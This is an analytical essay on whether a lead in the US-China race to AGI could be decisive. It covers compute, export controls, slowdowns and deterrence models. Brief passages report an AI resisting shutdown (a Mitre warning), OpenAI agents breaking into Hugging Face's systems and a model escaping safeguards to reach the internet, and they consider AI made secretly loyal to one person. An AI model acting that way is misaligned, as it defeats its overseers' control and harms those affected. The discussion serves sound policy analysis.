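| Leader's time lead | Speed needed for a 20-year gap | Speed needed for a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 times normal | 10 times normal |
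| 1 year | 20 times normal | 30 times normal |
| 6 months | 40 times normal | 60 times normal |
| 3 months | 80 times normal | 120 times normal |

If progress is roughly ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expects, only a lead of two or three years is long enough. A three-month lead would be enough only if progress were about ten times faster still and troops already had the new weapons, as the coalition's troops had guided bombs, stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

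Aschenbrenner's claim about "mere months" therefore depends on the first superintelligence being able to act almost at once, through hacking, a small swarm of drones that threatened every enemy leader, or a biological weapon aimed at particular ethnic groups. The Gulf War is not evidence that it could. The drones and the biological weapon would also need some manufacturing and testing, and none of the three would reliably prevent retaliation by submarine.

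### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That period is the closest historical test of what a state can do with a decisive weapon that no one else has. The monopoly helped end the war with Japan. Soviet leaders feared it, which may have made them more careful during the Berlin crisis of 1948–49.

The American nuclear monopoly didn't force the Soviet Union to give up control of Eastern Europe or stop the Communists from winning China's civil war. The threat of nuclear attack was not believable in ordinary disputes, because few people thought the United States would destroy Soviet cities over elections in another country. Some historians once argued that President Truman had bombed Japan partly to influence the Soviet Union. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls that thesis overstated and reports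 that historians now agree ending the war was Truman's main concern.

The United States also had few bombs at first, and its air force struggled to work out how to deliver them. The Soviet Union had a very large army in Europe. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and did not want to be the aggressors in another war. A monopoly on AGI might go unused for similar reasons, although a quiet cyberattack would be easier to justify than a nuclear attack.

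Some differences between AGI and the atomic bomb favour the AGI holder. AGI could help design new weapons, build factories and plan strategy, which a bomb could not do. It might also offer ways to put pressure on rivals without killing anyone. Other differences favour the rivals. China and Russia have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas the Soviet Union had none in 1945. The US atomic monopoly also lasted four years, far longer than any recent lead in AI.

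The start and end of a monopoly on AGI would be harder to detect than those of the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American decisions about diplomacy and demobilisation after the war depended on guesses about how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. The guessing stopped when American filter papers picked up traces of the Soviet test of August 1949. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that a rival's first superintelligence would probably leave no such trace. A leader might therefore keep preparing to use a monopoly it had already lost.

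### Electricity, and whether AI will spread faster

AGI may be more like electricity than a bomb. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies, which improve continually and have uses almost everywhere, change military power slowly, through many separate applications and by making a country's industry more productive. Engineers introduced the industrial dynamo in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on factories until the 1920s and did not spread across a wide range of military uses until the Second World War.

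Ding and Dafoe also argue that countries with a strong civilian industry in a technology benefit most from it. Before the First World War, the Russian military sponsored electrical research and made advanced electric mines, but Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers for important components. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. Russia lost the battle, and about 100,000 of its men were captured, largely because it had almost no signal communication. Yet Russia kept closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe take this as a sign that general backwardness does not fully explain Russia's failure with electricity, though they accept that one case cannot prove a theory.

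On the same timetable, AI's largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. By then, having trained the most engineers and equipped the most units would matter much more than having had the first powerful model. Ding and Dafoe reject the view that general-purpose technologies quickly spread to weaker countries and even out the balance of power. If they are right, a slow transition could favour the United States or China for decades.

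Ding and Dafoe's paper predates ChatGPT, and AI has since spread much faster than electricity did. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that about one person in ten was using large AI models, just over three years after ChatGPT appeared. Ding and Dafoe themselves note evidence that new general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than earlier ones did. Unlike the dynamo, AGI could also do some of the work that made earlier transitions slow, such as redesigning factories and training staff.

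However, widespread use of AI is weak evidence of military change. Millions of people can ask a chatbot for advice while an air force still buys aircraft as it did before. Small expert teams can adopt AI much sooner than large organisations can, so the slow adoption of electricity is a poor forecast for cyberwar, though a better one for whole armies unless robots and AI managers replace much of the workforce.

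### Keeping control of the AI

None of these routes helps the leader if its AI pursues goals other than the leader's. Mitre warned senators that an AGI might act against its operators' intentions and resist being shut down. A leader that used copies of the same AI to design its weapons, defend its networks and command its drones could lose all three at once. Smaller failures could also hurt the leader. Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots, which an enemy would look for.

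Checking that an AI is safe uses up some of the leader's lead. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, thinks it may have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to do this. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind if its rival did not pause, and Aschenbrenner expects it would not dare to stop.

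Governments are most tempted to skip the checks when they pursue the quickest routes to power. A government can save months by letting AI write the attack plan, judge whether it will work and carry it out, but people then have little chance to discover a mistake or betrayal before the attack.

The AI might also obey the wrong person. Fearon cites a warning by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project could secretly make a country's AI workforce loyal to one individual. That individual could use the AI to take over the country that had won the race.

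## What determines who reaches AGI first?

Compute matters most, because good ideas, money and energy can only partly make up for a shortage of it. American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, but their lead in models is much smaller, partly because followers can copy a lot of what leaders discover. Who reaches AGI first will also depend on who is trying to and on whether a leader chooses to slow down.

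### Compute

A developer needs chips to train models, to run the experiments that lead to better ones, and to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output equals the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's equals that of 23 million. On these estimates, Huawei will produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The share is only 6% even at the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the bottom of its range for Nvidia.

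Huawei's main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese factories make little of it, and Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. In 2028, Nvidia should have about 11 times as much usable memory as China can make for Huawei, and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, it would therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China produced would raise that to about 11%.

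These figures exaggerate the gap between the two countries' developers, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use its chips. Individual data centres offer another comparison. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia, which grew from 19,000 H100s' worth of compute in March 2026 to 81,000 in August. In November, Epoch AI put the August figure at about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. To match Colossus 2, a Chinese site would need about 1.2 million H100s' worth of chips, more than Huawei will make in all of 2026.

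Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72. But the software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Developers can still train models on those chips, but it costs them more.

### What can make up for fewer chips?

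Better algorithms are the closest substitute for more chips, because they get more out of the chips a developer already has. If algorithms make AI three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a developer with a twenty-fifth of its rival's compute could match that rival if its algorithms were almost three years ahead. But it would have to find those algorithms with far fewer experiments. Anthropic argues that algorithms multiply the effect of compute but cannot replace it, since the company with the most chips can test the most ideas. A small developer can still make an important discovery first, but it will struggle to keep doing so for three years without its rival copying its discoveries.

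A lack of talent doesn't seem to explain why Chinese developers are behind. Anthropic, which has an incentive to play them down, calls their researchers world-class and blames their lag on chips. After testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, said a growing number of Chinese companies were building models as good as China's best. Talent may matter more in the race between American companies, which can all buy the same chips. If AI takes over more of the research, a company with spare chips could use them to run AI in place of researchers it had failed to hire.

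A developer that is behind can train its model on a better model's answers in place of some of its own data. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese developers do this to avoid building their own systems for collecting and preparing data.

Money is useful mainly for buying chips, and American companies have much more of it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. On average, each American company therefore planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. But Alibaba couldn't catch up just by raising more money, because American law limits which chips it can buy. The Chinese government has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors without solving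 that problem.

Energy is China's clearest advantage. Cheap and plentiful electricity lets a developer run less efficient chips, and more of them. The Horinger site can supply its chips with 170 megawatts. Matching Colossus 2's computing power at the same efficiency would take about 2.4 gigawatts, and China could probably supply that much electricity sooner than it could supply the chips. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks that China might overtake the United States after 2030, because by then it may have learned to build the machines that print the finest circuits while American developers run short of power. Energy is likely to matter more the later AGI comes.

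### Security and government policy

A leading company that skips security work can move faster, but its discoveries are easier to steal, so it may not keep them to itself for as long. Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect the model's weights. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

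Governments can change the order more abruptly. In June 2026 a US ban on foreign access made Anthropic switch off its best models for everyone. Export rules could have a larger effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States let Nvidia sell China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could make in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 can do about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the sale would give China the computing power of about three million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output for 2026.

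### The order in late 2026

The leading American companies are so close that their ranking depends on which test is used and in which week. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index in mid-November. Amodei, quoted by Constantin, wrote at the end of that month that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

The best Chinese models are further behind, though estimates differ. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI compared American and Chinese progress using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, with a method similar to the one behind Epoch AI's index, and found that the American lead has tended to be about eight months.

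On CAISI's scale, a gain of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If GPT-5.5 had an 80% chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 24% chance.

The gap nearly disappears on some well-known tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition, with 96%, and scored 74% against 81% on a popular programming benchmark. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored only 44% against 78%. DeepSeek had reported results from benchmarks of its own choosing, which made the model look only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so its figure is more credible. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs America's export controls, so it's useful to have estimates from elsewhere:

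| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Best Chinese models, across five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Best open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6 or 7 months |
| Anthropic | Best Chinese models, overall | At least several months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on benchmarks it chose | About 2 months |

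Chinese models are more competitive on price. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. Lower prices help China spread AI through its economy but do little to help it reach AGI first.

### What unreleased models hide

CAISI's comparison covers only publicly available models. Suppose a Chinese model released today is as good as an American model released eight months ago. If the American company finished its model three months before releasing it, and the Chinese company finished its own two weeks before release, the real lag is ten and a half months. If those delays were reversed, the real lag would be five and a half months.

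Such delays may be getting longer on both sides. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. It also says that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed. Public rankings could therefore become less informative about who is ahead as that starts to matter more.

Most of the observable leads between American AI companies are shorter than a delay of a few months in releasing a model. Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can say with confidence which of them has the best model today. The companies may not know either, since they don't see each other's unreleased work. A company could reach AGI first without knowing it was first, or rush to beat a rival that was actually behind.

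### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what others publish. A paper, or even just the news that a method works, can save a follower months of failed experiments. Open-weight models help even more, because followers can build on them directly. These models mostly help developers that are behind, including American ones.

People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Amodei, Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief AI scientist) and John Schulman (of the start-up Thinking Machines) all used to work at OpenAI. A new employer may not get the previous employer's code, but it learns which approaches are worth pursuing. This narrows leads between American companies more than America's lead over China, because most researchers who leave one American company join or found another.

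Distillation works even when the leader publishes nothing, because the follower needs only the answers from the leader's model. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Anthropic says a Chinese state-owned outlet called it the "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on.

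Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake, because the follower trains on answers that are only as good as the leader's model. The follower also needs a fair number of chips and, most importantly, access to that model. If a company built an AGI and used it only for its own research, outsiders would have nothing to distil. Distillation has kept followers within months of the leader on ordinary models, but it might fail at AGI, when catching up would matter most.

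Someone who stole an AGI's weights would immediately eliminate the leader's lead in models, even if the leader had never released the model. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only a tenth as many copies, and would probably fall behind again as the leader's larger AI workforce built the next model. If both had similar amounts of compute, the theft would end the lead.

The United States might be the thief. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first.

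### Could policy lock in a lead of one to two years?

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. They would have to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and curb distillation. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, American companies make a breakthrough in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. In its other scenario, the United States leaves the loopholes open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by putting its models to use faster.

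A rough calculation shows how large a lead better controls could produce. Suppose that the leader's training compute quadruples every year and that better algorithms make it three times as effective. The leader's AI then improves as if its compute were growing twelvefold a year. A follower that has the same algorithms but *k* times less compute will be ln(*k*)/ln(12) years behind. If its algorithms are also out of date, it will be further behind:

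| Leader's compute, relative to follower's | Lag with the same algorithms | Lag with algorithms a year out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 9 months |
| 5 times | 8 months | 13 months |
| 11 times | 12 months | 17 months |
| 25 times | 16 months | 21 months |

Anthropic cites a study which estimates that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the table's assumptions, American developers would then lead by 12 to 17 months, depending on how well they kept their algorithms secret. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but a two-year lead would require a larger compute gap and very good security.

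China could do better than this if it gave most of its chips to one developer, since America's chips are divided among several companies that also have customers to serve. The lead would also be shorter if AI sped up research everywhere, and if progress were twice as fast, every lag in the middle column would halve. The capability gap would stay the same, so the leader might lose only time in which to use its advantage.

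Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposals. It sells closed models, and Chinese developers offer cheaper ones that customers can run themselves. Denying those developers chips or stopping them from copying Claude would protect Anthropic's sales. Chinese commentators have noticed similar conflicts. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June only days after it reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

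There is independent evidence that the chip shortage hurts China. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of catching up. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

But the controls have not yet widened the American lead in models. By CAISI's estimate, that lead has stayed at about eight months, and the lead over open-weight models in cybersecurity shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Anthropic blames loopholes in the controls. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East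 Asia, which is legal because the law covers the sale of chips, not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

These loopholes are real, but they make Anthropic's argument difficult to test. Anthropic treats Chinese companies' complaints as evidence that the controls work, and their good models as evidence that companies are getting around the controls, so almost any result would fit its argument. The best test would be whether the lag grew after Washington closed the main loopholes, but nobody has been able to run it.

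Critics of export controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry. Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it benefits when they do well. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips were about as powerful as Huawei's average chip of 2026, their combined computing power was roughly that of 29,000 Nvidia H100s, or a fortieth of Colossus 2. If Meituan's claim is true, a Chinese company can train a large model without Nvidia chips, but this doesn't show that it can compete with the largest American developers.

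Whether chip export controls help America reach AGI first depends partly on when AGI arrives. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so the controls could matter a great deal if AGI comes before then. If it comes in the late 2030s, they may have given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and enough time to catch up. In either case, a single theft of model weights could wipe out America's lead, so the controls would not lock it in.

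### Is China trying to be first?

China could be behind partly because it has other priorities. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing on measures of progress that matter less in Silicon Valley. They want models that need less compute, wide adoption by businesses, and AI in robots and other physical products. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI too, but Chan describes it as a less important goal for the industry as a whole and for the officials who oversee it.

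CNAS reaches a similar conclusion by considering four views of China, including the view that it is pursuing AGI, and finding some truth in each. It adds that AGI, the main goal in Silicon Valley, may never become the main goal in China.

Chan attributes China's choices to a shortage of resources as well as to government policy. A company that cannot get a million chips has good reason to work on efficiency, even if it is aiming for AGI. If Chan is right, China's goals could change quickly once it had more chips, or once an American company seemed close to AGI. China's earlier spending on robots and AI adoption would still help it use an AGI that it built second.

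American companies have had financial reasons to describe China as a rival in the same race. Transformer reports that the defence software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won lucrative contracts. Anthropic now says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects a continuing contest in which a country could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

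If China isn't racing to AGI, the American lead is safer than it looks, but it is also weaker evidence of what China could do if it tried. An eight-month lag with perhaps a tenth of the compute would then be impressive, and more worrying for Washington than if China were already trying as hard as it could.

### Who is willing to slow down?

A leader can also lose its place by choosing to be careful. In late July 2026, more than 1,100 people, most of them staff at leading AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter saying that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which Sam Altman said had affected him more viscerally than any earlier security breach.

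Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone might be safer if all the AI companies slowed down, but each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Altman said that developers may have to "pace" AI to give society time to prepare, but did not promise that OpenAI would do so alone.

In September, Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly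 reduce the danger.

President Trump brought the companies together on 29 September but did not ask them to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), its terms are to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". If companies follow it, the checks may delay some models by days or weeks, but a company that ignores it faces no obvious penalty.

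On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own. It had delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic is also transferring more than 100 people, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models.

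The six-week delay could set Anthropic back significantly. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points, and recent record-setting models beat the previous record by only about two points. But Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks of progress, because its researchers can keep working on algorithms and data in the meantime.

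For now, the 14-day wait sets a company back much less. Waiting 14 days loses about a day and a half of progress if the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one did, and 14 days' worth if it doubles the speed. A company therefore loses the most progress when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The Reuters story it carries attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait over time.

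According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, because one of them had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Both companies admit that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

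*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a leading company has the most influence over its rivals, because they copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. But Amodei admits that staying ahead also makes the whole field move faster. He now wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit both the use of AI to improve itself and the pace of frontier progress.

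A law would let American companies slow down together without losing ground to each other, but they would still lose ground to China. A six-week delay would shrink an eight-month lead to about six and a half months. The delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for would put China ahead if Chinese developers kept up their present pace. They might not, since they would have fewer new American models to copy, but Amodei doesn't want to rely on that. He wants to keep export controls in place while seeking an agreement with Beijing, and he rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AGI first.

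## How would rivals respond, and does the prize justify racing?

A country that expects AGI to give its first owner a decisive advantage has reason to sabotage or attack a rival's project before it succeeds. That reason grows stronger as the expected advantage grows. Whether racing still makes sense depends mostly on whether the rival would race anyway, and the main models of the race are built on different assumptions about that.

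### Why a rival might attack early

If AGI would let its owner disarm rivals, they would need to act before the leader had it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that if a rival could still deter the leader afterwards, the leader's advantage would not be decisive. So anyone who believes AGI would give a decisive advantage should expect rivals to act beforehand.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's project will let the rival dominate it, and that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project. Attacking would cut its risk of domination by 15 percentage points. If it considers domination and a major war equally bad, it should attack whenever the attack has less than a 15% chance of starting such a war. The government's estimates could be wrong, though.

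Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and each weakens the case for racing. Rivals might not realise what is at stake, but then they have no reason to race either. The leader might keep its project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required. Or rivals might think they can win, but then the race is close and the leader may lose. A rival that did attack might use cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the leader would not respond with an all-out nuclear war.

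*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that this would happen. Politicians who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a project that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion might make another government just as desperate. Secret hacking could add to the danger, because a country might enter a crisis expecting to win, unaware that its rival had already broken into its systems.

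### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), no country tries to dominate the others with AI because it expects them to disable its project first. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because both would be destroyed.

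The rival would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the rival would have good reason to go this far, because the leader could dominate it if the leader kept control of a superintelligence, and the AI could threaten everyone if the leader lost control. They also think sabotage would cost less than an all-out race and be less likely to fail.

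Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, offers some support from game theory. In Root's simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root finds that "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the situation less stable. However, the simplest model predicts that both sides will sabotage each other, whereas MAIM is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary by making the threat of it believable.

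### Would the threat work?

A threat deters only if both sides know what would trigger it. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries would need clear red lines they could monitor. AI progress may have no such lines. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, there would be no obvious moment to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war.

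MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups, yet open enough for rival states to see their progress and sabotage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important projects to become much more secure, partly because AI can find and fix flaws in their systems. A rival that could no longer hack into a project might only be able to threaten it with missiles.

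Missiles might not do enough damage. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. At the pace of progress assumed earlier for the American lead over China, a country that lost half its compute would lose only about three months. An attacker would have to disable about four-fifths of the leader's compute to cancel an eight-month lead, and the leader could start rebuilding immediately.

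Bombing data centres also wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to train very advanced AI without huge data centres, by using better chips and spreading the work across many sites. They conclude that MAIM could delay progress but not stop it permanently.

The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could cause the war it is meant to prevent. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a superintelligence there. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War stayed relatively stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. A leader in the race that expected sabotage might also hurry to finish before it happened.

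Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence completely, because a race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous. A threat of covert sabotage is believable, but the sabotage would probably gain a rival only weeks or months. Physical attacks could gain more time, but few governments would believe a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

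### The advocates' own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous even for the winner, which would have to avoid a war with its rivals, keep control of its AI and prevent whoever ran the AI from taking over the country. A country with an 80% chance of doing each would manage all three only about half the time.

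The third danger, and the easiest to overlook, is that an AI that could defeat a foreign superpower could also give the people controlling it enormous power at home. A race would encourage a government to develop this AI quickly and in secret, without consulting the public. The United States could therefore lose the democracy it was trying to protect, even if it won the race.

On these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a "trust dilemma" and propose that countries monitor one another. They are optimistic about monitoring because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful in 2026, when companies sell their most powerful models to the public and use them to do AI research.

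The argument is strongest against people who expect AGI to bring world domination. Someone who expects only a large economic advantage has less to fear from a rival's attack, but also less reason to race.

### How the prize changes the decision

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple scores to show how the decision depends on the prize. They begin with the scores an advocate of racing might give, then lower one score to reflect the dangers of a race and another to reflect doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage:

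| Outcome for one country | Advocate's scores | Greater dangers | Greater dangers and smaller prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the advocate's scores, racing is the dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing scores 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing scores 2 instead of 0. So both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Greater dangers alone don't change the choice, because even if they lower the score when both race from 2 to 1, a country that holds back while its rival races still gets 0.

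When the score for racing alone falls to 3, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a country with even slight doubts about its rival would race. If the score fell just below 3, a country that was confident enough in its rival's restraint would hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the illustrative numbers only to rank the outcomes. They also leave open whether losing control of AI would be worse than losing the race. If it is worse, the score for mutual racing could fall below 0, and a country might do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

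Their case for restraint relies heavily on one country's choice affecting the other's, which the table leaves out. Suppose China is certain to race if the United States does. Racing then gives the United States a score of 1, as in the last column. If American restraint reduces the chance of China racing to 40%, holding back gives the United States a 60% chance of scoring 3, or 1.8 on average. On these scores, holding back is better whenever it brings the chance of China racing below two-thirds, but with the advocate's scores it would have to bring that chance below one-third.

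### Two models, two answers

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, analyses the same choice. In its basic model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. Each can proceed at a normal pace or accelerate by taking less care. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both incur a loss *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

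When its rival is careful, a country gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 40 and *x* be 30%. The left side is then 0.2 × 60, or 12, and the expected results for one country are:

| Choices | If *c* is 5 | If *c* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
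| Both are careful | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 53 | 38 |

When the shared cost is 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 20, neither wants to accelerate if it expects the other to be careful, so restraint can last. A smaller prize has a similar effect. If second place were worth 90 instead of 40, the left side would fall from 12 to 2, and even a shared cost of 5 would make restraint stable.

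Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that continues until someone develops AGI. Until then, ordinary AI progress brings benefits, some of which countries may lose by breaking an agreement. These benefits matter most when AGI is far off. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, the benefits carry 19 times as much weight as the net gain from racing for AGI. At 50%, the two carry equal weight. So if racing for AGI brings a net gain, an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

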